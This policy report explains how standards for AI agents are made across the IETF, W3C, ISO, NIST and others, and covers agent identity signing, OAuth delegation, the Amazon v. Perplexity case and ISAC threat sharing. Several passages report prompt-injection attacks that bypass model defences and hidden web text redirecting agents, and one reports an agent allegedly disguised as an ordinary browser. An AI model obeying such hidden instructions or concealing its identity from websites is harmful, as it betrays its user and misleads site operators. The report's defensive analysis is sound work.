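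IETF working groups settle questions by "rough consensus", as judged by their chairs, rather than by counting votes. A group reaches rough consensus when it has considered and answered each objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. Under the IETF's guidance, five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred only repeat a point that the group has already answered. One serious flaw can also hold up a text that nearly everybody likes. The rule limits what a company gains by sending many employees, but it gives chairs a lot of discretion, so participants can appeal their decisions.

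This method works better for engineering faults than for conflicts of interest. In early 2025 the IETF set up a group to write a standard for websites to state how AI companies may use their content. Publishers and AI companies wanted different things from the standard, and the group missed its first target date of August 2025.

Final approval also differs between bodies. The IETF's steering group asks the whole organisation for comments before it approves a text. At ISO, a draft normally needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote. It also fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so a bloc of countries can stop a draft that most others want.

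Testing products against the standard comes last and is easy to neglect. A company may test its own product, or an independent body may certify it. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, runs a certification programme in which companies run their software through a shared set of tests. Testing can stall if nobody pays for the tests or if the standard is too vague to define a clear pass or fail.

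It is also harder to test whether an agent will resist hidden instructions on a web page it has never seen than to test whether a message has the right format. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of comments sent to NIST, reports that two research groups cited attacks that bypassed models' defences more than 90% of the time. Princeton researchers argued in the same proceeding that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent with 99.9% reliability would still fail once in a thousand tasks, so a tester would need thousands of trials to distinguish a compliant agent from a slightly worse one. Several companies told NIST that it is better to put at least one fixed control outside the model, such as software that refuses any payment above a limit. A standard for that kind of control could use an ordinary pass-or-fail test.

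### Where the work happens

Six organisations do much of the work relevant to agents. Three are the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation. The others are the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers; a joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC); and the Coalition for Secure AI, which publishes security guidance.

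| Venue | Who may take part | Main funding | Who decides | Work that bears on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual; no membership | Meeting fees, sponsors, the Internet Society | Working group by rough consensus, then the steering group | Group opened in 2025 on how bots and agents prove who they are |
| W3C | Member organisations and invited experts; anyone in community groups | Membership fees that rise with revenue | Consensus, with a council for formal objections | Community drafts, including WebMCP |
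| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | National bodies' dues, sales of standards | National bodies, by vote | General AI standards on vocabulary (2022) and management (2023) |
| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs its intellectual-property agreement | Membership fees, certification, sponsors | Working groups draft, members vote | Community group on AI identity; 2025 white paper |
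| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone may contribute to its projects | Corporate membership fees | Members' board for the budget, maintainers for each project | MCP; AGENTS.md; the goose agent |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Anyone may contribute; sponsors govern | Corporate sponsors | Sponsors' board and a technical committee | Agent security principles (2025); MCP security guide (2026) |

People represent themselves at the IETF, their employers at the W3C and their countries at ISO. In theory, an engineer with a good argument and no employer can therefore have the most influence at the IETF. The same engineer could join ISO's work only through a national body. The IETF and W3C also publish their standards for free, while ISO sells most of its standards.

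The Agentic AI Foundation started with three projects. MCP is a protocol that companies have put into products, and four versions came out between November 2024 and November 2025. AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, is a simple format for telling coding agents how to work on a particular piece of software, and goose is an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

WebMCP applies a similar idea to web pages. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed that a website could give a browser's agent a list of functions, such as "change booking", so the agent doesn't have to guess which button to press. In the case of the traveller whose agent booked the wrong flight, the airline could have used WebMCP to specify a single date format, which would have removed one possible cause of the error. But the proposal comes from a W3C community group, which is free to join and cannot issue a W3C standard. A working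 group of W3C members would have to take it up, and the W3C would then expect evidence that independent browsers could implement it.

ISO and IEC have published more general standards. Their 2022 vocabulary defines an AI agent, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate shows that the company has a process for assessing risks and correcting faults. This gives customers some reassurance, but agents from two certified companies may still be unable to communicate with each other.

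In March 2026 the threat-modelling subgroup of a community group on AI identity wrote the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Like the W3C's community groups, the community group can study a problem and propose work, but only a formal working group can write a specification.

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an older standards organisation. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal were its leading sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI were also among the founders. Under its 2025 principles, agents should remain under human governance, work within set bounds and leave records that others can verify. In January 2026 it published a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, with controls for each. This guidance is useful to engineers setting up agents, but it does not give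 websites a yes-or-no test for the agents that visit them. The coalition has made the most progress as a forum where companies pool security advice.

### The US government as convener

The United States government supports these bodies instead of writing binding specifications itself. NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through CAISI, and warned of a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents could not work with each other and with outside data. Three days later Austin Mayron, then CAISI's acting director, described its task as developing voluntary standards that help industry adopt agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026).

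NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out the initiative's three pillars. The first is industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for companies. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies. The second pillar supports open-source protocols, partly with money from the federal National Science Foundation. The third funds research on agent identity and on security tests, whose results could help protocol designers and customers comparing products.

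These pillars address weak points in how standards are made. A government meeting can bring a problem to the attention of companies that would not otherwise have met. Public grants can pay to maintain and secure open-source code that many companies use but none wants to fund alone, and they can pay for tests for the same reason. Government does not decide at any of these points whether a company must implement the result.

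CAISI had begun asking for advice before the launch. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, counted more than 80 substantive replies. The most common recommendation was that NIST extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view, as did Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so support extended beyond companies that wanted less regulation.

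The trade associations also wanted guidance to remain voluntary. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against assuming that every company has the capacity of the largest cloud providers, because small developers could not comply with guidance based on that assumption. Other respondents made requests close to what they sell. Okta, an identity software company, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy recommended its own naming system. A filing can be both technically sound and self-interested, so NIST has reason to compare the answers before acting on any of them.

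*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. Commenters wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. Because the analysis records only the beliefs of people who chose to reply, it cannot establish how common the threats are.

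CAISI also planned online listening sessions for April on the obstacles to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education. To take part, organisations had to submit a page about the obstacles they faced, and places were limited. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* especially encouraged experts who buy, evaluate and install AI systems to join, but did not seek out patients, borrowers or students. Such experts know why a hospital has not bought an agent, but are less likely to know what happens to a patient when an agent cancels the wrong appointment.

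At a conference in May, CAISI's head of applied systems, Stevie Bergman, said that pilots and evaluations with experts in each sector could lead to papers and guidelines, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under that name, it worked with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, published as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

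Other parts of NIST have also published work on agents. In October, NIST continued its series on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists remaining work, including updating NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users.

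On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, and is taking comments until 18 December. Shared terms could help later drafters, because companies cannot agree on a defence against prompt injection if they use the term for different attacks. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its existing security catalogue for a particular use. One would cover single agents and another several agents working together.

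Nine months of work have produced guidance, analysis and common terms as inputs to a standard. Companies can use the incident practices now, but the work so far offers little help to a website deciding whether to admit a particular agent.

### NIST's AI consortium

NIST also works with outside organisations through a more permanent body, its AI consortium. It announced the consortium in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and shifted its emphasis towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Its aims now include promoting the use of AI developed in the United States. Some earlier work continues, and NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

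Six task groups do the work. None is specifically about agents, but one could affect how agent standards are made. It writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that NIST and the members make as thorough as possible before handing them to private standards bodies, which decide whether to adopt them. The first will cover how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. With a zero draft, government helps write the first version of a standard, as Anthropic did for MCP. This method suits subjects such as testing, where many organisations want a standard but no company has a strong reason to draft one.

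According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join the consortium, including foreign ones, and they must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. Each member signs a research agreement that names every employee who will take part. The agreement also limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a fixed statement, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST understandably wants to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but the restriction could also make it hard for a member to tell the public that a draft favours large companies. At the IETF, by contrast, anyone can read the working groups' mailing lists and quote the arguments.

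NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the new arrangement by its results.

### The European Union and Singapore

The European Union gives government a stronger role at the beginning. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can send a formal request to the European standards organisations, which can accept or refuse it. Experts from national delegations then write the drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

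The Commission used this procedure for its AI Act. In May 2023 it asked two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafters missed the deadline of the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let some texts skip the final vote if they had already passed an earlier one.

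A government that commissions standards can ensure that someone works on matters with little commercial appeal, such as record-keeping, but it cannot make experts agree by a set date. The request for standards under the AI Act also predates today's agents and follows the Act's categories of risky use, such as recruitment and credit. A record-keeping standard could help investigators trace a hiring agent's decisions, but an agent that changes a travel booking may fall outside those categories.

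In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that regulates and promotes the digital sector, published its own voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under its four parts, organisations should assess risks beforehand and limit what an agent can access, make specific people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

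The framework recommends that companies setting up an agent require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people who approve many requests may stop reading them. The traveller approved only a login. A screen that showed "6 May" before the agent paid would have given her a chance to catch the mistake. The framework does not specify how the airline's system and the travel company's software should exchange that date, so it complements a technical standard but cannot replace one.

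The authority could publish quickly because it did not need agreement from dozens of national bodies or rival companies. It asked for comments and examples after publication and can revise the text itself. But a framework from one government has no special standing elsewhere. Dominique Lazanski, who negotiates on standards for the UK government, told the Internet Governance Forum that different regional approaches could make it hard to deploy agents worldwide. A shared technical standard can reduce that problem, since companies could use one format for an agent's records even where governments disagree about who may demand to see them.

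### Large firms, rival protocols and slow consensus

Large firms can afford to send people to every venue. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI, hold the top tier of membership in the Agentic AI Foundation, and appear on NIST's list of the first consortium members. The operator of a small website could send someone to one meeting at most. This imbalance adds to the general danger that companies will write rules to suit themselves. Even if every body treats arguments fairly, a company represented in all of them learns first what is coming and can take a proposal that fails in one to another.

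Labor and civil-society groups also take part in these bodies. The consortium's first members included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, along with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, belongs to working groups on agents at the Agentic AI Foundation, according to its *NIST RFI Response*. But membership alone does not make it easy to contribute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said on the same panel as Bergman that technical discussions have often made it hard for other professionals to see where their work fits.

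Paying for underrepresented groups to take part in standards work would help more than inviting them again. The EU already gives grants to organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in European standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts and attend meetings, but they do not have the votes that national bodies have. A similar grant could pay for a consumer group to follow one agent protocol from first draft to final test, and would cost little compared with what the large companies spend.

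A second complaint is that companies publish rival protocols. In September 2025 Google published a protocol for payments by agents, and later that month OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published another for purchases. A shop may have to support both or turn some customers' agents away. This burdens small shops most, while a large platform can support whatever protocols its customers use.

Some of this rivalry is only apparent. MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other, and one system can use both. Protocols that do compete sometimes merge, as when IBM folded its own protocol for communication between agents into Agent2Agent in August 2025, two months after Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation. Competition can also show which design works before everyone has to adopt it. That may justify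 a year or two of experiment, but the argument weakens once businesses have built on incompatible systems, because each then has a reason to resist a merger.

Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a start-up that sells security for agents, argues that NIST is too slow. In PYMNTS's *Washington Moves to Set Rules for AI That Acts on Its Own* (2026), he says NIST took about two years to finish its AI Risk Management Framework, during which generative AI arrived and spread through businesses. He says NIST is now responding to agents with "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening". Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, partly conceded the point in May, when he said standards experts had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems.

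MCP went through four versions in about a year, which shows that a quicker process is possible. But the first version had no way to check permissions for remote tools, and developers who built on the early versions had to change their work as the specification changed. A slower body might have caught the omission before publication, though it might also have published after most companies had settled on something else.

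Fast and slow standard-setting suit different material. Message formats can change every few months if old and new versions remain compatible, and companies find faults in the formats by using them. Requirements that auditors or courts will rely on need to stay the same for longer. Drafters can also save time by reusing what already exists, which was the most common advice to NIST. For example, MCP's method for permissions comes from OAuth, an IETF standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account with another.

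## How a website recognises an AI agent

The norm that automated visitors should identify themselves is almost as old as the web. It began as a custom among people who wrote crawlers, and companies and the IETF later turned parts of it into specifications. Since 2025 it has also been central to a lawsuit in which Amazon accuses another company of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser.

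### Robots.txt and the user-agent label

In 1994, some crawlers were overloading the servers they visited, so the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a way for websites to direct them. The site's owner places a text file called robots.txt at a fixed location on the site, listing the pages that a particular crawler, or all crawlers, should not fetch. Crawler authors agreed on the convention through a mailing list, and it remained informal until the IETF published it as a standard in 2022. Under the standard, the rules are explicitly not a form of access control, and a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages.

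A site can single out a crawler because browsers and crawlers send each request with a user-agent label, a line of text that names the software. The sender can write anything in this label. In the 1990s some sites sent their best pages only to Netscape's browser, whose label began with "Mozilla", so Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a label that began with the same word, and Chrome's label still begins with it. Agent developers today have a similar reason to use a false label, because a site may block an agent that identifies itself and admit one that looks like Chrome.

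Robots.txt therefore works only if visitors choose to obey it, and the label is reliable only if they tell the truth. It is also unclear whether robots.txt applies to agents at all. When a person asks an agent to open one page, the agent's developer can argue that the person is the visitor and the agent is just the browser. In its documentation, Google takes roughly this view of fetches that a user triggers. A website owner could answer that the visit uses as much server capacity as a crawler's visit and that nobody sees the advertisements.

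Some sites also check network addresses. Google publishes the addresses its crawler uses, so a site can detect other programs posing as the crawler. This works less well for agents, because an agent on a rented server may share its address with unrelated programs, and an agent running in someone's browser uses that person's address.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a cryptographic signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the early drafts, and the IETF opened a working group on it in 2025. The method builds on an existing IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. An operator creates two linked keys. It signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one.

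If the travel company in the earlier example had used Web Bot Auth, its agent's visit to the airline's site would have gone roughly like this:

```
ONCE, IN ADVANCE (travel company)
  create private_key and public_key
  publish public_key in a standard file on the company's domain

FOR EACH REQUEST (the company's agent)
  details = {
    site:      the airline's domain
    operator:  the travel company's domain
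    key_id:    a short code that identifies public_key
    created:   10:00:00
    expires:   10:01:00
  }
  signature = sign(details, private_key)
  send the request with details and signature

ON ARRIVAL (airline, or its network provider)
  if there is no signature:
      treat the visitor as unidentified
  otherwise:
      key = public key from the operator's domain, or a saved copy
      if the site is wrong, the time has run out,
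      or the signature does not match key:
          treat the visitor as unidentified
      otherwise:
          look up the airline's policy for this operator
          allow, limit, ask for a login, or block
```

The signature covers the airline's domain, so another site that received the request could not pass it on to the airline under a different name. The expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse a copied request, and the operator can add a random number so the airline can reject a second copy even within that minute. The airline alone controls the last step. It might let every signed agent search for flights but allow only a few operators' agents to change bookings.

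A valid signature proves that someone with the travel company's private key signed those details for that site at about that time. It does not prove that the operator is honest, because a fraudster can also buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. It also does not show that the agent is still following its user's instructions, since hidden text on a comparison site could redirect an agent without affecting its signatures. The signature in the example leaves out whatever the agent typed into the airline's form, so it could not show whether the agent entered 6 May or 5 June. The underlying standard also lets operators sign a fingerprint of the contents, which would have given the airline its own evidence of which date the company's software sent.

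A missing signature proves very little, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests either. A site can use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but not to detect agents that pose as people.

OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Later that year, Amazon's cloud division added signing to the browsers it rents to agent developers. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon can check signatures for the sites they protect. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* dates to October 2025, applies cryptographic checks to agents that make payments. Nearly all the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose studied in the summer of 2026 still had no verified identity.

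That could change quickly, because Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent traffic. If Meta signed Muse's requests, it would do more to make signing the norm than if a thousand small developers signed theirs.

### Whose authority the agent carries

An airline that knows which company runs an agent still has to find out whether the traveller allowed that agent to change her booking. The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as a common but bad pattern. The site cannot tell the agent from the customer, and the agent can do everything the customer can.

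OAuth, the login standard that MCP already uses, avoids this by replacing the password with a token. The travel company's app would send the traveller to the airline's own login page, where the airline would ask whether the company may change her bookings. If she agreed, the airline would issue the company a token, a piece of data representing this permission. The agent would present the token with each request, and the airline would check that the token was genuine, still valid and covered the action. The travel company would never see her password, and the airline's records could show that the company had acted for her.

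Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST warns that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An extension to OAuth ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief would need both to use it.

Tokens can also grant too much. Permission to "change bookings" might cover every booking the traveller has, on any date and at any price. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app ask for a much narrower permission, such as moving one booking to 5 June for at most $300. Komaitis and Chowdhury's "authority layer" would need this kind of permission. But if the travel company's software had also written the wrong date into the permission, it would have prevented the error only if the traveller had noticed the date when the airline asked for her approval.

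When an agent delegates work to other agents, each one needs enough permission for its part of the task and preferably no more. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original permission along the chain of agents and narrow it at each step. One reader commented on the post that the agents could drift from what the user had authorised even if every identity and permission in the chain were valid. Narrower permissions make such drift less harmful but do not detect it.

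The traveller should also be able to withdraw the agent's permission. She could ask the airline to cancel the token, but some systems check tokens without contacting the issuer and would accept a cancelled one until it expired. Engineers therefore prefer tokens that last minutes instead of months. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also recommends short-lived agent identities that an organisation can revoke. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the US government has advised its own agencies on the same problem. Cancelling a token stops the agent's next request but does not restore a flight it has already cancelled or recover data it has already copied.

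When users have to approve each step, they stop reading the requests, a problem Singapore's framework describes. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user for information can ask for a password, which would bring back the problem that tokens were meant to solve. AI companies are trying out "flight plans", in which the user checks and approves one list of actions instead of a series of prompts.

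### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds working examples of security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026 it proposed doing the same for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out five areas of work: distinguishing agents from people, granting agents permissions, linking each agent to the user who delegated the task, logging its actions, and tracking where its data came from.

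In its concept paper, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should last for only one task, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to grant the minimum permissions to software whose next step nobody can fully predict. Identity specialists were already working on similar questions. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, calls for clearer practice on authentication and treats delegated authority among highly autonomous agents as a long-term problem. In its comments to NIST, an OpenID Foundation (2026) group said the difficulty is that agents need detailed answers about permissions from identity systems that are still maturing.

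The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST promised a practice guide based on systems it would build in its laboratories, and other material in the meantime. The August post used the responses to list common mistakes. The October post, by Booth and three colleagues, set out design principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. None of this material is binding, though a federal agency or a large customer could write NIST's advice into its contracts.

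NIST chose to start the project with agents inside businesses, where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the first phase and may cover public-facing agents later. Their list of candidate standards includes OAuth and MCP but not Web Bot Auth. The project therefore does not address the airline's problem for now, although the airline could use the guide to manage its own agents.

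NIST started with employees' agents because a company can require them to carry proper credentials, but has little or no control over an agent that a customer brings. Fisher and Galluzzo note that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. They also argue that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. The government has not solved the simpler problem of employees' agents either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

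### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser, Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon for a user with an account there. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon tried to block the agent and sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, and Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025.

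No US statute clearly requires a shopping agent to identify itself to a website, so Amazon relied on anti-hacking laws. The main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order later that month, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports. On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order and sent the case back to the lower court.

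The decision depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about what to do on the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant, being a tool, cannot access anything in the legal sense. They also noted that the statute carries criminal penalties, and that a ruling for Amazon might expose ordinary users to prosecution.

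The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon could still bring other claims, such as breach of contract or interference with its business. Amazon told Engadget it remained confident in its case and was considering what to do next.

The hacking ruling might not protect the travel company in the earlier example. Its agent used a browser on a rented server, so the company's own system contacted the airline's. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor advise companies that run agents to avoid such direct connections. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to run agents inside their users' browsers. If they do, more agents will share their users' network address and login, which makes them hardest for a website to recognise. Signing is also harder in a user's browser. A developer cannot safely put one private key on millions of personal computers, because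 somebody would copy it, so it would need a separate key for each device or a server that signs on request.

Amazon called Perplexity's conduct "a textbook violation" of the law, while Perplexity argued that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Both arguments have some merit. A shop that stores customers' card details and home addresses has good reason to want to know when software is operating an account. But Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that another company's agent may skip.

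Several public-interest groups sided with Perplexity on the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a joint brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. The American Civil Liberties Union joined a separate brief against Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. One can agree with these groups about the hacking laws and still think that Comet's agent should identify itself. The two questions became linked because Amazon wanted to use the agent's identity to exclude it. Developers will be slow to accept a norm of identifying their agents if doing so mainly gets the agents blocked.

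### Privacy, small developers and gatekeepers

How identification affects the privacy of an agent's user depends on who runs the agent. A signature from OpenAI reveals little about any one customer because so many people use its agent. If someone runs a personal agent with its own domain and key, the agent would present the same identifier at every site. The sites could then compare records to track that person across the web, and clearing cookies would not prevent this.

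Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a possible solution from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent's owner would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier for the agent. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would mean little to a stranger, but the registry could trace it to a responsible person. "Pairwise" identifiers differ from one site to the next, so two sites could not match them. A website could ignore the identifier for a product search, check that one exists before a small purchase, and ask for proof of the agent's authority before a large transfer of money. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive records and release them only through legal process after harm occurred.

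The registry would then hold the records that websites no longer had, so hackers would target it and governments might be tempted to use it. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a central registry could expose sensitive information about agents and their owners, and they recommend collecting as little as possible. They also warn that identity systems can burden people who have to prove that they are not agents. Adoption would be voluntary at first, so the plan would initially do little about owners who don't want to be traced. But it would let honest owners accept responsibility without revealing their names to every shop their agents visit.

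A small developer can easily sign its agent's requests with a pair of keys, a file on a domain and some free software. Recognition is harder to get. A website may treat a valid signature from an unfamiliar developer no better than a missing one, and the developer may have to apply separately to each network company that keeps a list of approved agents. A developer can instead rent browsers from a company that signs for its customers, but the signature may then identify only the rental company. Websites could make recognition easier to get by letting unfamiliar signed agents make a few low-risk requests and raising the limit as they behave well. Signing would then let small developers build a record of good behaviour, which anonymous visitors cannot do.

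The strongest objection concerns the companies that do the checking. Most websites will rely on a network provider such as Cloudflare to verify agents rather than write their own software. Cloudflare, which says it serves about a fifth of all websites, helped draft the specification, decides which agents appear on its list of verified ones, and sets defaults that many small sites never change. It also rents out browsers for agents, so some of the traffic it classifies comes from its competitors. If it wrongly classified a new agent as hostile, the developer could lose access to much of the web at once.

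Cloudflare's defenders can answer that the protocol is open. Akamai and Amazon can check the same signatures, each site owner can override the network company's settings, and Cloudflare has proposed a common format that anyone can use to publish a list of agents and their keys. A developer can also find out why an agent failed a signature check, whereas outsiders cannot inspect the network addresses and patterns of behaviour that network companies used to judge visitors long before signatures existed.

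Although the protocol is open, access still depends on network companies' lists of approved agents and their default settings. These companies could publish their criteria for approving agents, give reasons for refusals and offer an appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. A consumer or competition agency could test whether they follow those criteria by sending identical, properly signed agents to the same sites, one under a large company's name, with its consent, and one under an unknown name. If the unknown agent fared much worse despite behaving identically, the agency would have evidence of the unequal treatment that Chan wanted governments to watch for.

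## How cybersecurity information sharing works and what it has achieved

A website can use a signature to identify the company that runs an agent, but not to detect that the agent recently read a page with hidden instructions. To learn that, the website would need a warning from someone who had seen the attack. Companies have exchanged such warnings about ordinary cyberattacks for more than 25 years. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from US government auditors, who found that organisations sign up to receive warnings far more readily than they send them.

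### From a presidential directive to the ISACs

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 to protect systems the economy depends on, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned many of these systems, so the government could not defend them alone. In a white paper explaining the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) told officials to "strongly encourage" companies to create an information sharing and analysis center. The government would help start the center, but the private sector would decide its design.

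The directive suggested modeling the new center on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which collects reports of illness and looks for patterns. The center would likewise gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and send out what others could use. It would have no regulatory or police role, since companies may be reluctant to report break-ins to their regulators. The FBI would run a separate government center for warnings and investigations. The directive also ordered a study of whether companies could face liability for sharing information, a problem Congress later addressed in the 2015 Act.

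The white paper described a single center, but industries built their own. Banks opened the first ISAC in 1999. The National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, where government and telephone companies already worked together, became its industry's ISAC in early 2000. This is according to NSTAC, a committee of executives that advised the president on telecommunications. Nineteen technology companies formed the fourth ISAC in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001). The United States now has more than two dozen, for industries including aviation, health care and electricity.

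### One warning, step by step

Suppose the airline in the traveller's case belongs to an aviation ISAC. An employee reports an e-mail that links to a copy of the airline's staff login page. The security team finds that two colleagues have already typed in their passwords. Their computers have since downloaded a program that keeps contacting an unfamiliar server.

Before warning anyone, the team removes identifying details and other information that other airlines don't need, such as the two employees' names, the layout of the internal network and the cost of the damage. It shares the threat indicators they need, which are the address of the fake page, the address of the server and the program's "hash", a short code computed from a file that lets others recognise an exact copy. The team also briefly explains how the attack works.

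The team then uses a Traffic Light Protocol label to show who may see the warning. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains these labels, which teams in many countries use.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
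| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The airline chooses amber, so the ISAC may pass the warning to its members but nobody may publish it. The labels are not legally binding by themselves, but an ISAC can make following them a condition of membership, and other members may stop sharing information with a member that ignores them.

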